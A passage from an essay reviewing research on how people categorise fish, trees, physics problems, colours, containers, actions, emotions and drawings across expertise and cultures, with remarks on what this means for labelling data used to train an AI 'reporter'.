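In *free sorting*, a researcher gives a participant a stack of cards, each with something like the name of a fish or the text of a physics problem. The participant sorts the cards that belong together into as many piles as seem right, then explains each pile. Some researchers also ask the participant to merge the piles into larger groups until merging no longer makes sense, and then to split the piles into smaller ones. This produces a branching classification with a distance between any two cards: 1 if they share one of the smallest piles, 2 if they are first grouped together one level up, and so on. A researcher can then correlate one person's distances with another's, or with those in a biologist's taxonomy.

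Researchers need the explanations because people can make the same piles for different reasons. In *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Medin, Ross and colleagues give the example of the woodtick, which has a category that closely matches the human concept "mammal" but depends on butyric acid. A person and a tick would classify things differently only if a mammal lacked the acid or the acid came from something else.

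*Induction tasks* test how people use categories to make predictions. The researcher tells participants that some kinds of thing have an unfamiliar property, such as a new disease or an invented enzyme, and asks which other kinds have it too. Because participants know nothing about the property, their answers should depend on which kinds they think are alike. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, describe a typical question. Disease A affects the eastern white pine and the weeping willow, while disease B affects the white birch and the river birch. Which disease is likely to affect more of the other kinds of tree?

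A model by Daniel Osherson and colleagues predicts that people will choose disease A, because its two examples cover the category of trees better. Coverage is the average similarity between each member of the category and whichever example it resembles more:

coverage = average over all trees t of max[similarity(t, example 1), similarity(t, example 2)]

The mixed pair covers a spruce, which resembles the pine, and a poplar, which resembles the willow. The two birches cover an alder well, but neither is much like a spruce. A preference for the less similar pair is called the diversity effect. When Coley and colleagues asked University of Michigan students similar questions about mammals, the students chose the more diverse pair 96% of the time. The task measures how people reason rather than how well they reason, because neither answer is obviously correct.

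Induction tasks can also reveal categories that people know very little about. Students at Northwestern University rated inferences such as "All trout have enzyme X, so all fish have it". Their confidence fell most sharply at the step from kinds like trout and oak to larger groups like fish and trees. Yet when Eleanor Rosch and colleagues had asked American students to list features, most of what those students knew was about fish and trees in general. Coley and colleagues suspect that the Northwestern students took the name "trout" as a sign that trout share important properties, without knowing what these were.

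### Physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 mechanics problems to eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The problems came from eight chapters of a standard textbook, three from each. Participants had to group the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper.

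Experts and novices made almost the same number of piles (8.4 and 8.6 on average), and both groups nearly reproduced their piles on a second attempt, so neither was sorting at random. But they grouped different problems together. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired problems that look quite different but can be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy for one pair and Newton's second law for another. Of the 20 category descriptions that more than one person used, the two groups shared only five.

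To check this interpretation, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which they varied the objects separately from the laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. The test was small, and they describe its results through individual sorters. A student who had taken one mechanics course grouped the problems by their objects. He also made a pile called "Conservation of Energy" out of two problems that mention energy but need conservation of momentum. He and the experts therefore used the same term for different distinctions, as Shaw and Gaines's specialists sometimes did. A fourth-year physics student grouped the problems by law but split the force problems by the objects in them. A professor's piles differed from the researchers' own classification on only one problem.

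The piles alone don't show why novices sort as they do. Experts took longer over the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for novices, which may mean that they worked further into each problem. In a separate exercise, eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how difficult a problem was. They largely chose the same words, which suggests that novices notice the important words but use them differently from experts.

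Chi and colleagues also gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems of a given type. On inclined planes, one novice talked about the angle, the block, its mass and friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, without saying how to use it. One expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and said when each applies. She then described the planes and blocks much as the novice had, so she appeared to have his categories as well as her own. She could probably have predicted how he would group the problems, but he would have had to learn how to solve them to predict her groups.

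Later studies make the contrast less sharp. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts judged mostly by the underlying principle but did worse when problems looked misleadingly alike. Novices relied mostly on appearances but could go beyond them. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave a sorting task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and compared them with graduate students. Some of the problems came from the 1981 study, as they explain in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, but the results differed from the earlier ones. The introductory students varied widely in expertise, and the 1981 study's sample of eight was unlikely to reveal that variation.

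*Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models* (2023) cites results from chemistry and biology similar to those from physics. It also describes a test by Rottman and colleagues in which people can sort cards either by subject, such as biology or economics, or by causal pattern, such as a chain of causes. Experts sorted more of the cards by causal pattern, and novices sorted more by subject.

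### Experts who disagree with the taxonomists

Training in physics brings people closer to the textbook's classification, but experience with plants and animals sometimes moves them further from the scientific one. Boster and Johnson (1989) had fishermen and novices sort the same ocean fish, and found that the novices' piles agreed better with scientific taxonomy. Medin and colleagues suggest that the fishermen used what they knew about the fish in relation to their own goals. The novices presumably relied mostly on appearance, which is a fair guide to taxonomy because related fish often look alike. If so, they matched the taxonomy better without knowing more biology than the fishermen did.

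Experts can also differ among themselves. Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997) compared three kinds of tree expert in the Chicago area, all of whom had worked with trees for at least ten years. The taxonomists did research, consulting and teaching. The landscapers chose trees that would suit a site and need little care, and the maintenance workers planted, pruned, treated and removed trees in parks and along streets. The landscapers tended to sort trees by purpose, while the maintenance workers and taxonomists kept closer to the scientific classification. Correlations with that classification ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 across the types of expert.

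Bailenson and colleagues (2002) found that American bird experts grouped birds in ways closer to scientific taxonomy than novices did. Medin and colleagues explain all these results by proposing that experience moves people towards scientific taxonomy when their goals follow its divisions, as a birdwatcher's do, and away from it when their goals cut across them. This is plausible, but they proposed it to summarise these studies, so the studies cannot count as a test of it.

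The tree experts also answered induction questions, including the one about the pine, the willow and the birches. Taxonomists chose the more diverse pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71%, and maintenance workers 27%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In *Expertise and category-based induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) tested the same three groups on three reasoning tasks.

The maintenance workers had good reasons for their answers. Almost all of them chose the disease of the two birches, often because birches catch diseases easily and people plant them everywhere, so the disease would have more chances to spread. They drew on what they knew about disease, while the model assumes that people will treat the new disease as a blank, a property they know nothing about. Maya farmers in Guatemala reasoned about mammals in a similar way. Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, point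 out that the farmers differ from Michigan students in so many ways that comparing only those two groups explains little. The Chicago workers share a country and a language with the students, so differences in country and language can't fully explain why the farmers and students reason differently.

Landscapers sorted trees differently from taxonomists but reasoned about them rather similarly, whereas maintenance workers sorted more like taxonomists but reasoned differently. On a reasoning task, the maintenance workers' piles were the best predictor of the landscapers' inferences, and the landscapers' own piles did not predict them. Landscapers evidently have botanical categories that they don't use when sorting cards. Designers who took a reporter's concepts of tree kinds from the landscapers' piles alone would miss these categories.

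### Agreement without an answer key

To say that two groups classify differently, a researcher needs to know how much people agree within each group. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) considered an anthropologist who knows neither the answers to a set of questions nor how much each informant knows. Their *cultural consensus model* estimates both from the pattern of agreement between informants.

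The simplest case uses true-or-false questions and assumes that a single set of answers is correct for the whole group. Informant i knows any given answer with probability Dᵢ, called the informant's competence, and otherwise tosses a coin. Two informants always agree when both know the answer, and agree half of the time when at least one of them is guessing:

P(i and j agree) = DᵢDⱼ + ½(1 − DᵢDⱼ)

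This rearranges to

2 × P(i and j agree) − 1 = DᵢDⱼ

Informants with competences of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, should agree on 74% of the questions. One pair's agreement gives only the product of their competences, but three informants make three pairs, which is enough to work out each one's competence. The anthropologist can then estimate the right answers by giving more weight to the more competent informants.

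With a larger group, researchers put the agreement between every pair of people in a table and use factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores that could reproduce it. If everyone draws on the same set of answers, one score per person is enough, because the agreement between any two people is the product of their scores. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the table it accounts for.

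Medin and colleagues accept that a group shares one model if the first eigenvalue is much larger than the second and accounts for a large part of the variation, and if everyone has a positive and fairly high score on the first factor. "Much larger" is partly a matter of judgment. In their work on fish, they accepted ratios of about 3 or more and found no consensus at ratios between 1.2 and 1.6. For sorting tasks, which have no right answers, they measured agreement by correlating the distances between items in different people's sorts.

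A sizeable second factor suggests that some people share something the general model leaves out. To find out who they are, researchers multiply the first-factor scores of each pair of people to get the agreement the general model predicts, then subtract that from the agreement they observed. If the remainder is larger within a group than between groups, the members of that group share something beyond the general model.

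A group can pass the consensus test even when it contains two camps. Take 32 people in two groups of 16, and suppose that any two people in the same group correlate at 0.627 while any two in different groups correlate at 0.5. The first two eigenvalues are then:

first = 1 + 15 × 0.627 + 16 × 0.5 ≈ 18.4

second = 1 + 15 × 0.627 − 16 × 0.5 ≈ 2.4

The ratio is more than 7 to 1, even though everyone agrees more with their own group than with the other. So a high ratio shows that people have a lot in common, but it doesn't rule out a systematic difference between groups.

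Christiano and colleagues left open how to combine many people's models into one "human Bayes net". The consensus model is one precise way to do this for a list of questions, provided that everyone is trying to give the same answers. If a minority has its own answers, the method gives its members low competence scores and discounts their answers. Medin and Atran describe the model as a tool for testing theories of culture, not as a theory itself, and note that it offers no guidance on which ideas to study. They say that as few as ten informants may be enough to establish the consensus where people agree strongly.

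### Two groups of anglers in Wisconsin

The tree experts did different jobs and, unsurprisingly, sometimes classified trees differently. Medin, Ross and colleagues looked for people with the same pursuits but different cultural backgrounds, and found them in north central Wisconsin. The Menominee, a Native American people, live there next to a mostly European-American community that the researchers call the majority culture. Experts from both groups had fished in lakes and rivers for about four decades on average, using the same methods to catch much the same species. Their priorities differed somewhat. The Menominee cared more about fishing for food, while the majority-culture anglers cared more about sport and prized large fish such as the muskie.

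Sixteen experts from each group sorted the names of 44 local fish species. The researchers asked them to put together the fish that "go together by nature" because, in their earlier work, most people told to sort by similarity had asked "similar in what respects?" and then sorted inconsistently.

The first two eigenvalues for the 32 anglers were 18.4 and 2.4, the same as in the example of the two camps. The two groups shared most of their knowledge of how fish go together. But after accounting for the shared model, only the Menominee agreed reliably more with each other than with the other group. Medin and colleagues conclude that the Menominee have the common model and an additional ecological way of organising fish.

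The experts' explanations show the difference more clearly. Majority-culture experts gave taxonomic or physical reasons for 62% of their groups, reasons based on human goals for 32%, and ecological reasons, such as living in rivers, for 6%. For Menominee experts, the figures were 33%, 27% and 40%. In the averaged sorts, trout was near other river fish for the Menominee and near other desirable game fish for the majority culture. The two groups' average sorts matched scientific taxonomy about equally well, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, so that measure alone would not have shown the difference.

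Experience does not seem to produce the ecological emphasis. In a follow-up with less expert anglers, the Menominee gave ecological reasons about as often as Menominee experts did. Less expert majority-culture anglers gave fewer taxonomic reasons and more goal-related ones than majority-culture experts did.

On average, the Menominee experts scored 0.68 on the first factor and the majority-culture experts scored 0.82. A project that trusted labellers according to their agreement with the consensus would have rated the Menominee experts lower, despite their equally long experience. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method. Four Menominee experts made only one level of piles, usually because they had sorted by habitat, which left less variation in their distances to correlate with other people's.

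In a second experiment, 15 experts from each group spent about an hour answering 420 questions about how 21 of the species affect one another, such as whether the northern pike affects the river shiner. Menominee experts reported a relation in 62% of cases and majority-culture experts in 46%. The two groups reported simple food-chain relations equally often, and the gap came largely from cases where each fish affects the other. For instance, majority-culture experts tended to say that northern pike eat walleyes, without adding that a large walleye may eat a small pike. Two thirds of the Menominee experts reported a mutual relation between walleye and smallmouth bass, compared with 13% of the majority-culture experts.

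### The same questions at a slower pace

These results could mean that majority-culture anglers lacked the idea that fish affect each other in both directions, or lacked the facts. They could also mean that the anglers knew about these relations but thought first of what one adult fish does to another, since they try to catch adult fish. About a year later, Medin and colleagues asked 14 experts from each group about 34 of the same pairs as part of a longer interview. This time the experts had about 30 seconds per pair instead of 6 to 10 seconds.

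| Relations reported for the 34 pairs | Majority culture, fast | Majority culture, slow | Menominee, fast | Menominee, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relations (mean) | 17.3 | 29.3 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| Mutual relations (median) | 1 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| One fish eating another's spawn (median) | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple food-chain relations (mean) | 10.1 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.8 |

At the slower pace, the difference between the groups was small and no longer statistically reliable. The majority-culture experts had caught up by reporting mutual relations and relations that involve eggs and young fish. In a third experiment, 14 experts from each group sorted 40 species by habitat. The experts agreed strongly, with no reliable difference between the groups. The majority-culture experts knew the habitats, though they had rarely used them when they sorted freely.

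This is good evidence that the groups differed mainly in what came to mind first, but it is not conclusive. The slow questions began as a filler task, and the researchers only later realized they could use them for this comparison. Besides being slower, the task had far fewer questions, was part of an interview that also covered attitudes to fishing practices, and included some different participants. With 14 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference in knowledge.

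If the interpretation is right, a reporter doesn't need two concepts of one fish affecting another. An angler who quickly answers that suckers have no effect on brown trout may well agree, after thinking for half a minute, that they do, because suckers eat trout spawn. The quick answer is then a labelling error that a human simulator would learn to reproduce, and giving labellers more time would help more than adding a second translation.

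Researchers can also look for concepts that a person has but didn't use, by asking them to sort the same things again on a different basis. The 15 cards in *Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology* (2020) suit this purpose. They show a mammal, a bird, an insect, a tree and another plant from each of three habitats. Someone who first groups the beaver with the woodchuck because both are mammals could then group it with the loon and the cattails because all three belong in wetlands.

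More time would probably not remove every difference between the anglers. Majority-culture experts classed redhorse and other suckers as "garbage fish", and the Menominee did not. The majority-culture experts also tended to release the largemouth and smallmouth bass they caught, which Menominee experts described as food. Like "weed", "garbage fish" depends on what people want, so two groups who agree completely about where a sucker lives and what it eats can still apply the phrase differently.

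## How languages and cultures divide the same domain

The anglers in Wisconsin all sorted the same English fish names, but people who speak different languages may have no matching names to sort. A reporter trained in one language may lack a word that a speaker of another needs to ask a question. The seriousness of this problem depends on whether the groups differ only in where they draw a word's boundary or, like the students who disagreed about darts, in which things they consider similar. If only the boundaries differ, a reporter could keep one record of which things are similar and apply each language's boundaries when it answers.

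### Colour names in 110 languages

Colour is a convenient first example because researchers can show the same samples to people anywhere. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that universal constraints govern how languages name colours, and that languages acquire their basic colour terms in a partly fixed order. *World Color Survey*, by Kay and Cook, describes how fieldworkers tested these claims with speakers of 110 unwritten languages, averaging 24 speakers per language. The fieldworkers showed each person 330 coloured chips one at a time and asked for the name of each colour. They then laid out all the chips and asked for the best example of each colour word.

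Over half of these languages have a single term for green and blue, which linguists call "grue", according to *Green and Blue*, a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*. Other languages have a term that covers black, green and blue, or one that covers white, red and yellow.

Still, colour categories are more alike across languages than chance would predict. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, found the centre of each colour term's range and measured how close each language's centres were to those of other languages. They then shifted each language's whole set of centres around the hue circle by a random amount and measured again. In 1,000 trials, the shifted centres never lined up as well as the real ones.

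One explanation is that colour words are a good compromise between simplicity and precision. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, model a speaker who has a colour in mind and a listener who must work it out from one word. The best naming system minimises

complexity − β × accuracy

Complexity is the number of bits the word carries about the colour in the speaker's mind. A language with two equally common words and a sharp boundary between them has a complexity of 1 bit, and one with eight such words has 3 bits. Accuracy is the number of bits the listener gains about the colour itself, and β is the weight given to accuracy. A higher β favours more words with narrower ranges. The systems in the survey were close to the theoretical optimum for some value of β.

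This would explain why languages with similar numbers of colour terms often place them similarly, without assuming that people are born with a category for blue. It still assumes that speakers of all these languages perceive roughly the same differences between colours. If so, a reporter could represent a colour by its position among all the others and then learn where each language draws its boundaries.

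Storing only the words would be risky. If a reporter has stored an English speaker's word for a vase, "blue", it can translate it as "grue" for a speaker of a grue language. It can't translate "grue" back into English, because the word doesn't specify whether the vase is green or blue. Ana's and Ben's bowls had the same asymmetry in a milder form.

### Several naming systems in one language

In *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, Lindsey and Brown (2009) grouped the survey's speakers by how each of them named the colour chips, rather than treating each language as having one way of naming colours. They found that the 2,367 individual naming systems fell into three to six patterns, which they call motifs. Each motif draws on a subset of the same 11 colour terms, and the same motifs appear in unrelated languages around the world.

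Several motifs usually coexist within one language. One speaker may separate green from blue while a neighbour uses a single word for both, and the neighbour's system may be closer to that of someone on another continent. Designers therefore couldn't choose the right colour concepts for a questioner from the person's language alone. A map showing the majority's name for each colour would also be wrong for many members of the community.

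The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, are an extreme case. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hadza participants left many colour tiles unnamed and agreed little about most of the rest. But when the researchers combined the participants' answers, rough versions of the familiar colour categories appeared. On this account, the community as a whole has categories that many of its members lack words for.

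Witzel objects, in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, that the tiles varied strongly in saturation, roughly how vivid a colour looks, so shared patterns across cultures could partly reflect which tiles were vivid. Lindsey and colleagues accept that saturation is associated with how people named the tiles but say that this doesn't change their conclusions. The objection somewhat weakens the case for universal motifs, but it doesn't explain why two speakers of one language give different names to the same tile, which is the finding that matters more for a reporter.

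### Sixty containers

Colour naming studies often take the underlying similarities for granted. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) measured similarity separately from naming. They asked speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese to name 60 ordinary containers from pictures. Counting only the most common name for each object, English speakers used seven names, Spanish speakers 15 and Chinese speakers five. One Chinese name covered 40 of the 60 objects.

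Spanish speakers used *frasco* for many objects that English speakers split between "jar" and "bottle", and they used several other words for the remaining bottles. Unlike blue and grue, these categories cut across each other, so for some objects neither language's name can be worked out from the other's.

Malt and colleagues also asked people to sort the pictures by how the containers looked, how they held their contents, and how similar they were overall. The three language groups agreed much more closely in their sorting than in their naming. Someone who says *frasco* and someone who says "jar" therefore seem to see much the same similarities among containers.

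This is encouraging for translation. If the resemblances are shared, designers can learn them from people in one country and reuse them elsewhere, and only the names need separate training. But the names may take a lot of training, because similarity alone doesn't predict them well. Malt and colleagues attribute this partly to each language's history, since a new object may take its name from an older one that it replaced. A reporter would therefore need examples of the names people use. The result also concerns groups, and average sorts can match even when individuals sort differently.

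### Cutting, breaking and tearing

One might expect words for actions to vary more across languages than words for objects, because the boundaries between kinds of action are less obvious. To examine this, Majid, Bowerman and colleagues (2007), in *The semantic categories of cutting and breaking events*, showed 61 short video clips to speakers of 28 languages, about three per language, and recorded the verbs they used. Most clips showed something being separated into pieces, such as a carrot cut with a knife, a plate smashed with a hammer or a cloth torn by hand.

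Majid and colleagues treated each verb as a pile in a sorting task, so two clips counted as similar in a language if at least one speaker had described both with the same verb. The 61 clips form 1,830 pairs, so each language produced a table of 1,830 ones and zeros. The researchers then used correspondence analysis, a statistical technique, to place the clips in a space where those that often shared a verb lay close together. *The cross-linguistic categorization of everyday events* (Majid, Boster and Bowerman, 2008) reports this work at greater length.

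Speakers almost everywhere kept opening, peeling and taking apart separate from cutting and breaking. Within cutting and breaking, the most important dimension was how predictable the point of separation is. A sliced carrot separates exactly where the knife is, whereas a plate hit with a hammer may crack anywhere. A second dimension distinguished tearing from everything else, and a third distinguished snapping a stick from smashing a pot. The layout for individual languages correlated with the overall layout at 0.83, 0.79 and 0.62 on these dimensions, respectively.

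The languages differed widely in their number of categories. Speakers of Yélî Dnye, from Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, described all the cutting and breaking clips with three verbs, while speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, used more than fifty. The category boundaries also differed. English speakers often grouped chopping a branch with an axe with other kinds of cutting, because both involve a blade, while German speakers grouped it with other sharp blows.

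These differences had limits. *Event categorization* (Majid, van Staden and colleagues, 2004) reports that nobody used one verb for both ends of the main dimension and a different verb for the middle. In 19 of the 28 languages, speakers had a verb they used only for the two clips of someone tearing cloth.

Even a small difference in where languages draw a boundary can mislead someone. Sranan, a creole spoken in Surinam, has the verbs *koti* and *broko*, which come from English "cut" and "break". Sranan speakers use *koti* for any clean separation, with or without a blade, so it covers snapping a thread by hand, which English speakers call breaking. Suppose the SmartVault's owner has tied a thread across the door as a seal, and a thief snaps it. The correct answer to "Did anyone break the thread?" is "yes". But if a translator uses *broko* in the question, a reporter that follows Sranan usage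 could answer "no", even though the predictor has represented the theft correctly.

The study is weaker evidence for a shared similarity space than the container study, because it inferred similarity from the verbs speakers used and didn't ask them which clips looked alike. Some languages had only one or two speakers in the study, and the scoring ignored how many of them used a verb, so the data can't show how much speakers of one language differ. Indo-European languages were also over-represented, which may exaggerate the agreement between languages.

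Children take years to learn the boundaries of these verbs, even if babies pick up words as fast as Wentworth and Lorell say. Majid and colleagues cite a study in which up to 31% of four-year-olds used a main verb for breaking to describe cutting paper with scissors. Seven-year-olds learning English still accept "break" for peeling an orange. Children's mistakes depend on the verbs of the language they are learning.

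### Mammals in Michigan and Guatemala

Living things are a harder test of cultural difference, because some people depend on them daily and others hardly notice them. In *The tree of life*, López, Atran and colleagues (1997) compared Michigan students with Itza' Maya, who live in the rainforest of northern Guatemala and depend on its plants and animals. Each group sorted the mammals of its own region and then answered induction questions about them.

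Both groups passed the test of cultural consensus, and their classifications resembled the scientific one and differed from it in similar ways. The Itza' made finer distinctions and took more account of ecology. Both groups also used their classifications to make predictions. If a disease affected one mammal, they expected it to affect similar ones, and they thought a typical mammal was a better guide to mammals in general than an unusual one.

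The groups differed on the diversity effect. Unlike the students, the Itza' chose the more diverse pair less than half the time. They often reasoned about how a disease could spread through the forest, much as the Chicago maintenance workers did with trees.

People raised in Michigan and Itza' Maya also agree on which level of a classification is most useful for prediction. Atran, Estin and colleagues found that both groups favoured the level of oak and robin over broader categories such as tree and bird. A reporter that described a new disease in terms of oaks would therefore give both groups a natural starting point. They might still draw different conclusions, because the Itza' would use facts about the forest that the Michigan students don't know.

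### Word meanings estimated from text

The studies described so far each cover one domain. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compares 1,010 meanings across 41 languages from ten families. It uses text instead of interviews, and represents words with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

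To compare a word with its translation, the researchers find the word's nearest neighbours in the first language, translate them, and check whether they are equally close to the translation in the second. In English, for example, "beautiful" is close to "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). In French, the translations lie further from *beau*, at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. Alignment is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions:

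alignment = ½ × (correlation from A to B + correlation from B to A)

Number words, words for time and terms for close relatives aligned best, many scoring between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37 and "water" 0.28. "Feather" and "branch" scored only 0.12, though people everywhere can see both. Verbs, conjunctions and prepositions aligned worst among the parts of speech. Thompson and colleagues suggest that numbers and family terms align well because a few relations organise them. Ten stands in the same relation to five in any language that counts in tens.

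When Thompson and colleagues compared two collections of English text, the average score was only 0.53. Relative to that baseline, "dog" is fairly well aligned, and "feather" is low but not as close to nothing as 0.12 suggests. The scores correlated only moderately (0.33) with people's ratings of how similar the meanings were in 201 pairs of Dutch and English words.

Some of the misalignment has little to do with concepts. Hungarian *hét* means both "seven" and "week", so its neighbours in the embedding space reflect both meanings, but Hungarian speakers don't confuse the two. An embedding also mixes what a word applies to with what people tend to say about those things, so embeddings of "dog" can differ because people write about dogs differently, even if they agree about which animals are dogs.

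Languages aligned better when their speakers lived closer together, when the languages were historically related, and when the societies shared more of 92 cultural traits. The link with culture remained after the researchers accounted for distance and language history. Noise in the text alone would not produce this link.

Thompson and colleagues found no reliable link between how concrete a meaning is and how well it aligns across languages. But *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of data and found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. The study covered Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. Meanings varied less within a domain than between domains. So the relations among animal words may match quite well across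 two languages even if the relations between animal words and food words do not. How well "dog" aligns therefore depends partly on which neighbouring words a researcher counts.

The essays suggest that a person's first language can leave traces in what they write in another. If so, having everyone label a reporter's training data in English would not remove all the differences between labelers.

### Emotion words

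People can't point to an emotion as they can to a chip or a container. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared words for 24 emotions in 2,474 languages. They looked for colexification, where one word names two concepts, as *hét* does. If languages in a family often use one word for both grief and regret, the researchers treat the two emotions as close for that family.

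The resulting networks differed considerably between the 20 language families. In the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, anxiety was close to fear. In the Austroasiatic languages, many of which are spoken in the same region, it was closer to grief and regret. Families spoken near each other tended to have more similar networks. In every family, though, the networks mainly separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones and agitated states from calm ones.

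A language may use one word for two feelings that its speakers can tell apart, as the Hungarian example shows. Even so, the shared structure is of limited help to a reporter. A reporter that knows a state is unpleasant and agitated still can't tell whether a given speaker would call it anger, fear or something that combines fear with shame. The dimensions common to cutting verbs specify an event much more precisely.

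### Billions of drawings

Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026) studied pictures to try to avoid words in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*. Their data came from QuickDraw, an online game that gives players 20 seconds to draw something for a neural network to recognise. The full collection contains 2.6 billion drawings of 344 concepts from 236 countries and territories.

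A computer program converted each drawing into a list of numbers describing its appearance, and another grouped drawings that looked alike. Most concepts split into a few recurring forms, with a median of two. People drew donuts one way, pizza either whole or as a slice, and phones as landlines or various smartphones. Drawings of things people handle tended to form clearer groups.

To compare countries, Pera and colleagues measured how strongly each one favoured each form. Suppose 60% of the pizzas drawn in one country are whole, against 30% elsewhere. The odds of a whole pizza are 60/40 in that country and 30/70 elsewhere, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. Two countries count as similar if they favour the same forms across many concepts. The researchers built three networks of countries, one from the drawings, one from the similarity of the concepts' names in each country's main language,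 and one from the World Values Survey, a global survey of beliefs and values. On the median measure, the drawings matched the survey 32% better than the words did.

That figure comes from a comparison based on the 100 countries with the most drawings, only 51 of which had suitable survey data. With the top 50 or top 25 countries, the advantage shrinks to between 3% and 4%. In a separate test on the top 50, words had a slightly stronger link with culture than drawings did when the researchers controlled each for the other.

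The word measure is also coarser than drawings, because it gives countries with the same main language identical values. It can't pick up differences between the United States and Australia that drawings can show. Part of the 32% may therefore come from this coarseness rather than from pictures revealing more about concepts than words do.

It's also doubtful that people who draw a thing differently have different concepts of it. Some people draw fish facing left and others draw them facing right, but nobody would say they disagree about what a fish is. Someone who draws a slice of pizza will still recognise a whole one. Like the answers the anglers gave in a few seconds, a quick drawing shows which example comes to mind first. To find a difference in extension, researchers would have to show people borderline pizzas and ask which ones count as pizza.

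The image measure mostly captures shape. The form closest to a slice of pizza was a triangle, while a whole pizza ranked 284th among the 344 concepts. This helps explain why similarity in drawings correlated only weakly with similarity in word meaning (average rank correlation 0.098). A reporter that learned its concepts from these drawings would treat a slice of pizza as more like a triangle than like a whole pizza.

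The sample has gaps as well. Players in the United States made 41.3% of the drawings, and players in Kenya about 0.03%. Pera and colleagues limited how many drawings each country contributed, but this can't correct for who plays online games within a country, and they had no information about players' age or education. The data also include only drawings that the network recognised. If the network didn't recognise a local way of drawing a house, those drawings would be missing, so the data may understate how much people's drawings vary.

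### Why the methods disagree

Researchers disagree about whether concepts are universal partly because their methods measure different things. Each method can also show a difference between people whose concepts match.

| Method | What it records | Why people with matching concepts might still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Where a word's boundary falls | They have different words, or a choice of several |
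| Judging similarity | Which things people see as alike | They compare different features |
| Induction | What people expect to go together | They know different facts about the case |
| Word use in text | What people say around a word | The word has other meanings, or they discuss different topics |
| Drawing | Which example people produce first | They have different habits or surroundings |

Naming exaggerates small differences. Two people may see a container almost identically, yet one calls it a "jar" and the other a "bottle". Similarity judgments smooth out such differences, so they tend to favour the view that concepts are universal. They can also miss a boundary that matters, as when an answer depends on whether Ben calls a vessel a bowl.

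Whether two groups appear to divide up animals the same way can depend on how they are compared. The Itza' and the Michigan students sort mammals similarly but reason differently about how a disease spreads among them. Some animal words align only moderately across languages in text, even when speakers would agree about the animals. For a reporter asked whether there is a dog in the vault, agreement on which animals are dogs matters most. If it is asked whether a disease will spread from dogs to other animals, its answer should depend on what the predictor has inferred about the disease, regardless of how the person asking would have reasoned.

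Agreement looks strongest for numbers and for familiar kinds of animals and plants. In text, it is also high for terms for close relatives. Colours and acts of cutting and breaking come next, since people share much of the underlying structure but put the boundaries in different places. Names for containers vary more than people's judgments of the containers do. Emotion words probably show the least agreement. This order is rough because nobody has measured all these domains in the same way.

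Even concrete questions can mean different things to speakers of different languages, because they contain prepositions as well as nouns. Majid and colleagues note that English, German and Dutch have related prepositions that divide spatial relations quite differently. English speakers say that a cup is "on" a table and a picture is "on" a wall, while Dutch speakers use *op* for the cup and *aan* for the picture. If someone hung the diamond from a hook on the side of its pedestal, an English speaker might accept that it was "on the pedestal", but a Dutch speaker who had asked with *op* would probably say it was not.

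## How speakers of one language differ, and what this does to training labels

People who share a language also disagree about where its words stop applying. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) reports a 1973 experiment in which the linguist William Labov asked people to name containers. Their use of "mug", "cup", "bowl" and "vase" differed widely when he changed a container's width, depth or contents, or removed its handle. They disagreed more about unusual containers than about typical ones. Ana and Ben's different cutoffs for "bowl" are therefore quite realistic.

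If designers train a reporter on labels from people like Ana and Ben, their disagreement enters the training data. The damage depends on how common such differences are and whether labellers notice them.

Some disagreement between people arises because individuals are inconsistent in their own answers, not because their concepts differ. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked Princeton undergraduates whether various things belonged to a category. On intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, the students disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers from one session to the next. To show that people have different concepts, researchers therefore have to find that each person agrees with themselves more than with other people.

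### How many concepts of a finch

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge similarity, half of them between animals and half between politicians. Each person had one target. Someone whose target was a finch, for example, chose whether a whale or a penguin was more similar to it. The nine other animals make 36 pairs, and every pair appeared twice. On each question, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

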